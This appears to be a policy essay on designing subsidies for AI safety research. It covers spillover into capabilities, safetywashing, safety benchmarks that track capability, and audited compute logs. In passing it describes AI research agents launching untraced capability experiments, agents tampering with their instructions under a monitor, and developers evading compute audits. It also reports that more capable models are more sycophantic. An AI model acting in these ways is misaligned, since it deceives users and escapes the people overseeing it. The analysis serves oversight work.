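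Requiring c to be near zero means a funder does not have to convert safety and capability into the same units. The requirement is also harder to abuse, which matters because researchers like to think that their work is good for safety, and developers have strong reasons to agree when it also improves a product. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that capability research already has plenty of people, so safety researchers can wait for others to build better models and then study them.

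The objection to the rule is that it would exclude much of the most valuable safety work. It ranks the project in the first row above the one in the second, although the second produces ten times as much safety and is better unless X is above 9. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude RLHF, many ways of making AI agents more reliable, and perhaps interpretability once it becomes useful. A defender of such work guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover entirely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, while adding a tenth more capability researchers would speed it up by about 3 percent. These guesses imply that e is below about a third.

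Requiring s to be greater than c is a reasonable compromise if a unit of capability does no more harm than a unit of safety does good. But the rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how many points of accuracy are equivalent to a point of anomaly detection.

The remaining test is very permissive, though it seems the natural one for a funder who wants to shift the balance of research. With 6 units of safety and 94 of capability, a project passes if it adds less than about 15.7 units of capability for each unit of safety. A project that adds one unit of safety and 15 of capability brings the totals to 7 and 109, which raises safety's share from 6.00 to 6.03 percent. A hundred such projects would bring the totals to 106 and 1,594. Safety's share would then be 6.2 percent, and capability would have grown 17-fold.

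The test is also easiest to pass where safety is most neglected. When the ratio of safety to capability research is 1 to 99, a project can add almost 99 units of capability per unit of safety and still pass. At 25 to 75, it can add only 3. A developer that cuts its own safety research therefore makes it easier for its next project to pass.

MATS guessed that an additional safety researcher is worth 5 to 10 capability researchers, which implies that X is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At those values, a project could add 5 to 10 units of capability per unit of safety before it did net harm. The project with 15 units would do net harm, although it raises safety's share. MATS has an interest in the answer, and its guess was about typical researchers in 2023, but a funder who uses the share as a goal is implicitly assuming an even lower X.

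Safety's share is still useful to measure, since a falling share can be a sign that safety research is not keeping up. But a funder that uses it as a goal also needs a limit on capability gains. The funder could base that limit on its own estimate of X, and lower the limit when developers are close to building something they may not be able to control.

Both s and c should count only gains that would not have happened without the project. If a developer would have found the same method a month later, the project's capability gain is one extra month of using that method. The safety gain may also last only a month, unless safety researchers use that time to produce something of lasting value.

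### Spillover in a model of compute allocation

Gan asks how much spillover matters to a regulator who must fix one developer's split of compute between safety and capability before anyone knows how safety research works. The regulator considers 13 possibilities and wants to avoid doing much worse than someone who knew which one was true. In three of them, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute does (e = 0.2).

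If customers can give up 11.5 percent of their service and later use the compute that capability research no longer needs, the chosen split is 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety research and 35.5 percent for customers.

| What is true of safety research | Probability of catastrophe under the fixed split | Under the best split for that case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case, no spillover | 58.1% | 58.1% |
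| Reference case, with spillover | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| More productive as total compute grows, no spillover | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| More productive as total compute grows, with spillover | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Weak, less useful for stronger models, with spillover | 98.1% | 97.8% |

Spillover itself cancels only about 4 percent of the benefit here. Raising safety research from 5 to 14.5 percent of compute speeds up capability research by about 2 percent, which shortens the 18-month stage by about six days. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without spillover.

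Not knowing about the spillover adds much more risk than the other uncertainties do. When safety research also advances capability, customers get better models slightly sooner, which partly makes up for the service they have lost. A regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety within the same limit on lost service and lower the risk to 53.2 percent. In the ten cases without spillover, the fixed split is almost as good as the best one. When Gan varies other assumptions, such as the length of the stage, not knowing about the spillover adds between 7.2 and 10.7 percentage points of risk in the worst case, while the other uncertainties add at most 1.1.

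The 0.2 figure is an assumption, and a project that removes a major obstacle to sale could have a far larger effect. The model also assumes that the regulator fully controls a single developer, with no rivals to react when that developer speeds up. A donor who pays for safety research lacks this control and cannot stop the developer from keeping the whole benefit of faster progress instead of spending some of it on more safety research.

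## Capability projects presented as safety work

Suppose a government pays developers 20p for every pound they spend on safety research. A developer that starts a new £1 million safety project must still find £800,000 itself, so it will go ahead only if the project is worth that much to it. If it instead describes £1 million of its existing capability research as safety research, it collects £200,000 and only has to do some paperwork. Even if auditors catch one such claim in ten, take the money back and impose an equal fine, the developer can still expect to make £160,000.

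Safetywashing is critics' term for presenting capability progress as safety progress. It adds to the leaked share d and is harder to detect than a diverted cluster because the project can run exactly as the application described.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why capability work is presented as safety work. Researchers do this to please grantmakers. Companies under public or regulatory pressure report "safety" scores that rise with any improvement in their models. People tend to count whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research, even if the same paper would look like ordinary capability work from other authors.

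Much of this requires no dishonesty. A researcher may sincerely believe that models will cause fewer accidents if they reason better, and apply to a safety fund on that basis. A project's history can help a funder judge whether the safety argument is sincere. If a team described its work as "faster reasoning" until a safety fund opened and as "reasoning for oversight" afterwards, it probably changed the description because of the money. A team that had made the safety argument for years without being paid for it probably believes it.

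Audits and fines deter people who knowingly mislabel capability work as safety work, but they do little about sincere disagreement over what counts as safety work. A funder has to settle that in advance by writing down what it will pay for. If the standard is vague, commercial pressure may determine how it is applied. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this to happen if companies must convince auditors that each new model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Westover predicts that dangerous development would continue with the auditors' approval.

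### Relabelled research in Chinese tax returns

Economists have measured relabelling in ordinary company research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that cuts a company's profit tax to 15 percent if it spends a required share of its sales on research. Before 2008 the required share was 5 percent for every company, and Chinese-owned companies outside the programme paid 33 percent tax. A 2008 reform lowered the normal tax rate to 25 percent and made the required share depend on company size.

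| Annual sales (yuan) | Research spending required, as a share of sales | Rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

A Chinese company with sales of 300 million yuan and taxable profits of 30 million would save 3 million yuan a year in tax if it could report 9 million in research spending. If it spent only 6.6 million, it could make up the difference by relabeling 2.4 million of office expenses as research. Chinese accounting rules treat research as a kind of administrative expense, alongside managers' salaries and business travel, so a company can easily relabel costs this way and an auditor may struggle to notice.

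Chen and colleagues used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 to count how many companies reported each level of research spending relative to sales. Companies clustered at the threshold for their own size, not at those for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which had low tax rates before the reform, began to cluster at 3 percent only after it ended those rates. The tax cut therefore almost certainly caused the clustering.

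They estimated the rise in reported research by fitting a smooth curve to the companies well away from each threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many companies would have reported each level of research without the tax cut. The rises in the table come from comparing these estimates with the actual counts.

The companies' other administrative costs fall abruptly at the threshold, which suggests that some companies relabelled these costs as research. For large companies, the fall equals about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Companies choose whether to qualify, so those above and below the threshold may differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each company can do more research, relabel other costs or ignore the programme. In this model, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported research.

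That figure could be too high, because some companies may really have moved money from administration into research, and others may have started counting research they had previously overlooked. But the study found no sign of companies understating their sales to reach the threshold or shifting costs from outside the administrative budget. Inventing expenses would also have been difficult, because China's tax authority keeps invoices for transactions between companies.

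The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported research, and the relabelled share of the increase can be much larger. The imaginary company relabels 2.4 million of its 9 million yuan, or 27 percent, but the tax cut has added no research, so the whole increase is relabelling. Similarly, a safety funder who hears that three quarters of a developer's reported safety research is real still doesn't know whether the funding added any of it.

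Relabelling also makes real research look less productive than it is. If a developer reports 100 units of safety research but 24 are capability work, the results of the other 76 will seem to have taken all 100. Chen and colleagues argue that the return on Chinese research looks low partly because of relabelling.

An AI developer could probably relabel research more easily than a Chinese manufacturer, since the same people, chips and training code can serve both safety and capability research. But there are few frontier developers, and an auditor could spend months on each. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that concentrating audits on a few companies matters. An ordinary tax credit makes relabelling easy because it spreads the authorities' attention over every company that claims it, while a credit with a threshold lets them examine fewer companies more closely. The ordinary credit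 is more effective where companies have little reason to relabel.

### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

A tax inspector can look for travel expenses among the costs a company claims as laboratory research, but a safety funder often has to judge projects by benchmark scores. If a model's score on a "safety" benchmark rises with its general ability, a developer can report progress on safety simply by training a bigger model.

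To find out which benchmarks have this problem, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests covering such subjects as general knowledge, medicine and mathematics. They rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its total on that combination:

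Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is the weight of that test. This single score captured 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. It captured 78 percent in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the later training that makes a model a chatbot. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

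The next step was to rank the models by capabilities score and by their result on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher result always meant a safer model. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. For n models without ties it is:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. Identical orders give 100 percent and opposite orders give −100 percent. Ren and colleagues also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the models' training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26.

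| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Handles language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would be expected to prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
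| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attacks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
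| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near or above that level is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 percent as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

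Researchers have used QuALITY and GPQA, which look like capability tests, in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. The results are more worrying where safety scores fell as capability rose. More capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The weapons result is close to inevitable, since models lose points on that benchmark for dangerous knowledge and capable models have more knowledge about almost everything.

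Small differences in how researchers measure a property can decide which group a benchmark falls into. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises a model for the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but also for being wrong. In a simplified form with a single level of confidence, it is:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

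A lower Brier score is better. Suppose model A is right 60 percent of the time and always assigns 60 percent confidence to its answers. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Model B is right 90 percent of the time but always assigns 99 percent confidence. It is overconfident, yet its score is about 0.10 because its accuracy more than makes up for its poor calibration. Across language models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that uses only the calibration part of the score.

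Ren and colleagues use these results to define AI safety research as work on clearly stated goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Reducing calibration error meets this definition, but improving the Brier score across models does not, even though a grant application could call both calibration research.

Benchmarks may be misused even when their designers warn against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are clear from the text. Its designers added these only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented them as a safety metric.

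### How much weight the correlations can bear

A property that improves with capability can still be very important. A medical chatbot that repeats common misconceptions will harm people, however closely TruthfulQA scores correlate with general ability. Ren and colleagues' argument is about additionality. Compute keeps getting cheaper and developers keep training larger models, so a problem that shrinks with scale will shrink even without safety funding.

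This is a good reason to prefer problems that persist as models get larger, but it depends on timing. If larger models will fix a problem in three years but it could cause a disaster next year, protection two years earlier may be worth funding. Scale can also reduce a problem without bringing it to an acceptable level.

A low correlation with capability does not prove that a safety benchmark is good. If someone scored models on safety by tossing coins, the average correlation with capability would be zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. A funder who rewarded low correlations alone would encourage researchers to design noisy or pointless tests.

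A bigger gap in the evidence for judging an individual grant is that the correlations compare different models, whereas most safety projects change one model. Suppose a training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score by six points without changing its mathematics or general knowledge. TruthfulQA scores will still have a correlation of about 80 percent with general capabilities across models, but the method is not capability work. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. They doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, and cite robustness research, where later papers abandoned metrics that controlled for general performance.

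Companies with more money might both train larger models and do more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not improve safety. The base models offer a partial check because they have not had the later training in which developers do most of their safety work. Among these models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 69.7 percent with capability, and MT-Bench scores had one of 64.2 percent. Safety training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the correlation on those two tests.

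A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models' scores, so the size of the differences between them matters too. If 26 models all scored between 70 and 71 on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100 percent, but a much more capable model would gain only a point, making the test nearly useless for safetywashing. Ren and colleagues therefore look for a steep slope as well as a high correlation. They found a fairly steep slope for ETHICS, but MACHIAVELLI scores hardly varied between models, so its −49.9 percent correlation does not mean that capable models behave far worse.

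With only 26 models, the correlations are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true value from about zero to almost 70 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the models share designs and training data. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are clearly above the line, but AdvGLUE++, a test of resistance to altered wording, has a correlation of 45.8 percent and could belong on either side.

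The correlations also change as models do. ANLI may once have measured something distinct from general performance, because its designers chose questions that the best models of the time got wrong, but by 2024 the two had become hard to distinguish. The models in the study are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which came before today's long-running agents. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations as training methods change. A funder in 2026 should treat the published correlations as a demonstration of the method and a warning about certain kinds of test, and ask for new figures before ruling out a project because of a correlation.

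### Sorting a developer's compute

Benchmark scores measure finished models, so they don't show a funder how donated compute is being used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to track how developers use compute, in order to slow AI development by limiting the share that goes to capability research. A funder could use the same records to check a safety subsidy.

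Under their scheme, a developer logs everything that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, the code and data it uses, the type of chip, the agent that started it and any further jobs or agents the job starts. Recording these further jobs and agents matters when AI agents do the research, because an agent working on a safety project could otherwise launch capability experiments that nobody would trace back to the project. For models answering questions, the log also records whether the output later feeds into training, and it includes transcripts unless a customer's contract forbids keeping them.

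The developer then converts compute from different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit the definition has many unclear cases, but say the exact line matters little as long as a developer can't advance capabilities a lot with compute outside the capability category.

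Every two weeks or so, the developer would publish the totals, an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability work. An outside auditor would verify the report. The 30 projects would be a random sample weighted by compute, so one large mislabelled project would be more likely to appear than a small one. If a fraction x of the compute in the category is mislabelled, the chance that the sample includes some of it is roughly:

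Chance = 1 − (1 − x)³⁰

This is about 84 percent if x is 6 percent, and about 45 percent if x is 2 percent. However, outsiders would see only the developer's own short description of each project. If they recognised a mislabelled project half the time, the chance of exposing the fraud when x is 6 percent would fall to about 60 percent.

Dean and Larsen identify seven points at which a company could attack the scheme, and single out two that require no outright lie. The first is the use of external compute. A developer might, for instance, pay a contractor to run its capability experiments and keep its safety experiments on its own logged chips, which would raise its apparent safety share. The second is classifying capability compute as something else, since staff can resolve every doubtful case in the company's favor without being told to. Dean and Larsen also warn that executives could lie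 and that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

Lifland, who proposed audited disclosures of this kind a week earlier, also argues that a company can get around almost any rule restricting AI research by using compute that nobody monitors. A company can get around the conditions of a subsidy in the same way if the funder logs only the cluster it donated.

Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure to cheat. In their blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

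An error of 6 percentage points would be tolerable for their purpose but could be disastrous for a safety funder. In their illustrative disclosure, a developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and most of the rest for customers. The reallocation they recommend would cut capability research to about 20 percent. If the true figure were 26 percent, it would still be far below the original 64 percent.

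Suppose a funder pays the developer to raise its other research from 4 to 8 percent of compute. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, mislabelled capability work could account for the whole increase. If it is 6 percent of the capability category, it comes to 3.8 points, almost as large as the increase. An estimate accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research may be useless for checking a small safety programme. The funder's auditor would have to examine the safety category itself, job by job, though this is a much smaller task than auditing the whole company.

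Non-capability research also includes more than safety research. Westover and Sheffield, who define capability work for the same kind of cap, exempt narrow product development as well as narrow safety work. Under their definition, a developer could increase its non-capability research by improving its phone app.

They want a definition that slows AI progress when regulators apply it, holds up when companies redescribe their projects, and lets experts agree on most cases. Counting everything a developer does as capability work would meet all three conditions, and they would consider doing this, by dropping the safety exemption, if the exemption proved too hard to judge. That is a sensible fallback for a cap, but under a safety subsidy it would leave no work eligible for funding.

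### Three borderline projects

Suppose a team trains a model to give a confidence level with each answer. Ren and colleagues' definition can count this as safety research, provided the team measures calibration error and not the Brier score. Dean and Larsen's rule, read literally, makes it capability work because it has a positive effect on capabilities. An agent that can estimate how likely it is to be wrong can check its work at the right moments and finish more tasks.

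They also describe non-capability research as having "minimal" capability effects, so the project would qualify if the gain were small. A safety funder would do better to use this looser reading and ask for the model's accuracy and task results before and after training. The strict reading would exclude much useful safety work, as would requiring a capability gain near zero.

A second team wants to train a critic, a model that finds mistakes in proofs and computer code too difficult for human reviewers. The team argues in its application that people will need such help to supervise systems more capable than themselves. That argument is reasonable, but a developer could also use the critic's verdicts to train a better mathematician or programmer, so the project falls on the capability side of Dean and Larsen's line. Ren and colleagues, who are also sceptical, report that "scalable oversight"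 has increasingly come to mean giving models feedback on their reasoning steps and improving their mathematics.

The team could make the project's safety purpose easier to test. It might plant sabotage in ordinary code and measure how much of it the critic finds, compared with other critics of the same general ability. The team would have to measure whether the new score is separable from capability, because Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks were distinct from capability.

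The hardest case is a monitor that watches AI agents doing research and stops any that tamper with their instructions. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed rewarding companies that shift resources from dangerous automated AI research, once it passes a set threshold, to work such as making further automation safer. The monitor fits that description well, and its designers may have no interest in capability.

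But suppose a developer runs 100 research agents, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a month, so it can expect one incident a month. The monitor prevents 80 percent of incidents, which gives the developer the confidence to run 1,000 agents. It can now expect two incidents a month and has ten times as many agents doing research, much of it probably on capabilities.

The monitor is plainly a safety project when it watches 100 agents, but when it watches 1,000 it also helps capability research a great deal. A reviewer could not tell from the application which of the two cases the grant would fund. Dean and Larsen's log would link each monitor to the jobs it watches, so an auditor could see the number of agents grow, but only after the grant had been spent.

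## Designing a subsidy that adds safety research, and testing whether it did

A funder can guard against each kind of loss, but every safeguard costs money or excludes some good work, so it helps to know which loss does the most damage.

### One subsidy, worked through

Suppose developers devote 60 units of resources to safety research and 940 to capability research, and a funder adds 100 units for safety. In the earlier formulas, let the leaked share be d = 0.2, the crowding-out rate k = 0.3, the fraction of withdrawn effort that goes to capability research v = 0.5, and the spillover e = 0.2.

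Of the subsidy's 100 units, 20 leak to capability and 80 pay for safety research. Others then withdraw 24 units from safety research, so it gains 56 units on net and grows from 60 to 116. Capability gains the 20 leaked units, 12 of the withdrawn units and 11.2 units from spillover. These total 43.2 units and raise it from 940 to 983.2. Safety's share rises from 6 percent to about 10.6 percent, or to 10.7 percent if spillover is left out because it is not a use of resources.

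The table changes one number at a time. Its last column gives the break-even harm per unit of capability, as in the earlier comparison of projects.

| Change from the main case | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety share | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 43.2 | 10.6% | 1.30 |
| k = 0 | 80 | 36 | 12.5% | 2.22 |
| k = 0.9 | 8 | 57.6 | 6.4% | 0.14 |
| d = 0 | 70 | 29 | 11.8% | 2.41 |
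| d = 0.5 | 35 | 64.5 | 8.6% | 0.54 |
| v = 0 | 56 | 31.2 | 10.7% | 1.79 |
| v = 1 | 56 | 55.2 | 10.4% | 1.01 |
| e = 0 | 56 | 32 | 10.7% | 1.75 |
| e = 2 | 56 | 144 | 9.7% | 0.39 |

Safety's share rises as long as the safety gain is more than 60/940 of the capability gain. With d at 0.2, the safety gain is 80(1 − k) and the capability gain is 36 + 24k, so the share stops rising when k reaches about 0.95. With k at 0.3, the share stops rising when d reaches about 0.91. The two losses compound, so with d at 0.8, the share stops rising when k reaches only 0.72.

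These limits are very loose. If a unit of capability does as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the subsidy becomes harmful once k passes 0.42 or d passes 0.29, but a funder who tracked only the share would keep approving grants well above those values.

Raising leakage (d) by 0.1 is slightly worse than raising crowding out (k) by the same amount. The increase in d reduces safety by 7 units and adds 7.1 of capability, while the increase in k reduces safety by 8 and adds only 2.4 of capability. But a funder can reduce d by auditing its own grant, whereas k depends on people with whom the funder has no contract. Estimates of k from other fields also range from below zero to slightly above 1, so k is the most important unknown. Spillover (e) is the other important unknown, since a large e can make the capability gain bigger than the grant.

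### Are the capability gains too small to matter?

Some people think funders should ignore the capability column. One of them, arguing online that alignment researchers should sleep peacefully, put AI investment at more than $600 billion a year and AI safety spending at less than $200 million. On those figures, a $100 million programme with the same loss rates as the main case would increase safety spending by 28 percent and AI investment by about 0.007 percent.

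The safety figure now looks too low, because Coefficient Giving spent more than $150 million on capacity-building alone in 2025. Much of the $600 billion, meanwhile, does not pay for research. Correcting both figures would still leave an enormous gap. The argument is right about ordinary leakage, since a university group that spends its leftover credits on faster training will not noticeably speed up AI.

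It is much weaker when the capability gain does not depend on the size of the grant. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on capability research, and a $5 million safety grant produces a tool that makes this research 0.05 percent more productive. The gain is worth $50 million a year, ten times the grant. Tools for automated research are the most likely example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an AI "research intern" that can do some tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete, and notes that an automated AI researcher can also work on safety. An automated safety researcher can also work on capabilities, so a funder who pays for one may be paying for both kinds of research.

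A subsidy that is tiny relative to the industry can also be large for the developer that receives it. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a modest discount for one developer can lower safety by changing how its rivals compete, and the industry's total spending does not measure that effect.

Even if the capability gain is small, the subsidy is hard to justify when k is close to 1, because the safety gain is then close to zero and the funder could have spent the money on something else.

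### Choosing recipients and topics

Giving the subsidy to organisations that do no capability research lowers d and the recipient's own part of k. American school finance offers some evidence that a recipient's room to offset a grant matters. Title I, a federal programme begun in 1965, gives school districts money to educate disadvantaged children. Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013), in *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, found that when the programme started, each dollar raised school spending by about 50 cents in the average southern district, and by more in districts that were less able to offset the grant by cutting local taxes. An earlier version of the study, *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, estimated the average at 46 cents and found that spending rose by almost a full dollar in districts with little scope to offset.

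The drawback of funding safety-only groups is that they often lack frontier models and the engineers to test a method at full scale. Funding them also does not stop the subsidy from crowding out safety spending by developers and other donors.

A funder can reduce the developers' response by choosing topics that they have little commercial reason to pursue. This may also lower e, because work that doesn't help sell a product is less likely to improve one. But developers may never use the results. Suppose a project on a commercial topic has a k of 0.8 and developers are certain to use its results, while a project on a neglected topic has a k of 0.1. For every 100 units of safety work, the first adds 20 and the second adds 90. The second is the better choice if there is more than about a 22 percent chance that developers will use its results.

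Developers can stop neglecting a topic quickly, though. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and was adding monitoring with that overhead. A funder who had started paying for monitoring research that spring, because developers seemed to care too little about it, could have found a year later that it was paying for work they would do anyway. A topic is more likely to stay neglected if its benefits go mostly to outsiders than if developers have not yet had a bad enough incident.

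### Matching grants

In a matching grant, the funder adds money in proportion to what the recipient spends. This should lower k, because each unit of safety research costs the developer less. The developer in the earlier example values total safety research at 60 ln S and does 60 units on its own, so a gift of 60 units adds nothing. If the funder instead pays half the cost of every unit, the developer pays 0.5 per unit and continues until 60/S equals 0.5, at 120 units. The developer still spends 60 of its own money, the funder adds 60, and k is 0.

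Most funders would want to cap such an offer, but a cap can cancel its effect. If the funder will match only 20 units, the developer collects all 20, pays full price for any more, and stops at 60 units in total. It cuts its own spending to 40, so k is 1.

The funder could get the 120 units for half the price by matching only what the developer spends above its old 60. The developer then adds 30 units and the funder adds 30, so k is −1. In theory this is by far the best of these offers, but the funder has to know what the developer would have spent anyway. A developer that hears about the scheme in advance can postpone safety projects to lower its baseline. A fast-growing developer will exceed 60 units even without the match, and will collect it for research it had already planned.

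Matching requirements have a poor record in government. GAO's *Proposed Changes in Federal Matching and Maintenance of Effort Requirements* (1980), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that matching rules often failed to make state and local governments commit their own money. Even when the rules worked, they could distort local priorities and screen out the neediest applicants. Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, reduces this last problem by covering a larger share of the cost in poorer states.

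A safety funder would face a worse version of the same problem. Small nonprofits struggle to raise matching funds, while large developers can raise them easily but are also the recipients most likely to have done the work without help. The Norwegian electronics companies described earlier paid their half from existing research budgets. Matching therefore suits a funder with a reliable baseline and a developer that has valuable safety projects it has chosen not to fund.

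### Rules that recipients keep up their own spending

GAO advised Congress to use matching more sparingly. Where Congress wanted to stop grants from replacing local money, GAO recommended a standard "maintenance of effort" rule, which requires recipients to keep up their own spending. Title I has had such a rule for decades, along with a requirement that federal money "supplement, not supplant" what schools would otherwise receive.

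These rules came after early abuses. According to a 1970 complaint, a New Mexico district charged arts and crafts to Title I on the theory that they would improve children's "small muscle" coordination. The government presumed that a district was supplanting if it used Title I money for something it bought for other schools with other funds, had bought in earlier years with other funds, or had to provide by law (Gordon 2016, *Increasing Targeting, Flexibility, and Transparency in Title I*). A safety funder could easily adapt these tests, for example by refusing to pay for an evaluation that a developer ran last year at its own expense, or for a risk assessment that a law already requires.

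The tests unintentionally encouraged districts to choose spending that was easy to audit, even if it did less for children. Districts often took pupils out of class to work with an assistant, because the assistant's salary was clearly an extra expense. Critics doubted that this helped and thought it might stigmatise the pupils. The law also let some schools pool Title I money with other funds, but in 2004 only 6 percent of the districts with such schools did so, and officials blamed accounting rules and fear of audits. A developer under similar rules might put its subsidised safety staff in a separate team on a separate cluster to make them easy to audit, even though the people training the main models could then ignore them.

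In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, Gordon (2003) tested whether Title I added to school budgets. The size of each grant depended on census counts of poor children, which the government updated only once every ten years. When the 1990 figures came into use, many grants jumped although local poverty had changed only gradually. Gordon compared about 7,000 districts over three years.

| Time since the new figures | Change in local revenue per extra dollar of Title I | Change in total school revenue |
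|---|---|---|
| One year | −$0.20 | +$0.98 |
| Two years | −$0.95 | +$0.54 |
| Three years | −$1.21 | −$0.04 |

The districts broke no rules, because they only had to keep state and local revenue above 90 percent of the previous year's level. Title I supplied about 2 percent of the average district's spending, so a district could offset a new grant completely without coming near the limit.

Later results are more encouraging. *Supplanting or Supplementing?* (Lee, 2026) compared districts on either side of a poverty threshold for extra Title I money between 2008 and 2017. It found no sign that districts just above the threshold collected less revenue for running their schools, but their spending on buildings and other capital was lower by 6 to 7 percent of the average. Lee suggests that tighter rules had protected operating budgets, so districts adjusted where oversight was weaker. That is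 plausible but hard to prove, because other things had also changed since Gordon's study, including new state funding formulas and annual poverty estimates that made grants harder to predict.

Outside education, GAO's *Federal-Aid Highways* estimated that states used about half of the increase in federal highway grants since 1982 to replace money they would otherwise have spent on highways. State and local spending on roads still grew over the period, but by less than it would have without this substitution.

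Whether a spending floor protects safety research depends on which spending it covers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of research resources, puts 60 into safety and receives a gift of 20 for safety research. If it has to maintain 90 percent of its total research budget, it can move all 60 units of its own safety money to other research and still comply. If it has to maintain 90 percent of its safety spending, it can withdraw only 6 units, so the gift adds at least 14.

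A fixed floor soon stops binding if the developer grows, as in the earlier example. If the floor is instead set at 5.4 percent of the developer's resources, it rises to 216 units when those resources quadruple. The developer could then withdraw at most 24 of the 240 units it would otherwise put into safety.

A floor based on the previous year can also discourage safety spending, since a developer that spends heavily this year has to spend more the next. The funder can avoid this by setting the required share from records that predate the programme. Lee's findings suggest that a floor on compute alone would leave the developer other ways to adjust. For example, it could keep the same chips on safety work while moving its best researchers to other teams.

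In 2015 Congress replaced the three presumptions with a broader test. Districts now have to show that they distribute state and local money among schools without regard to which ones receive Title I funds. Similarly, a developer would have to show that its formula for dividing compute among teams does not depend on outside grants. An auditor could check this more easily than estimate what each team would have received without the grants, but managers could still choose a formula with the grants in mind.

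### Limits on compute

A funder that donates chips can restrict what runs on them, which lowers d. This causes delays and prevents some research, because safety teams sometimes need to train a stronger model to study it. The restriction also does not cover the developer's other machines.

A limit on the developer's own capability compute would lower v, because compute withdrawn from safety would have to go to customers or other permitted uses. In the main case, lowering v from 0.5 to 0 cuts the capability gain from 43.2 units to 31.2 but leaves the safety gain at 56. A funder who wants more safety research would therefore still need to require a minimum level of safety spending from the developer.

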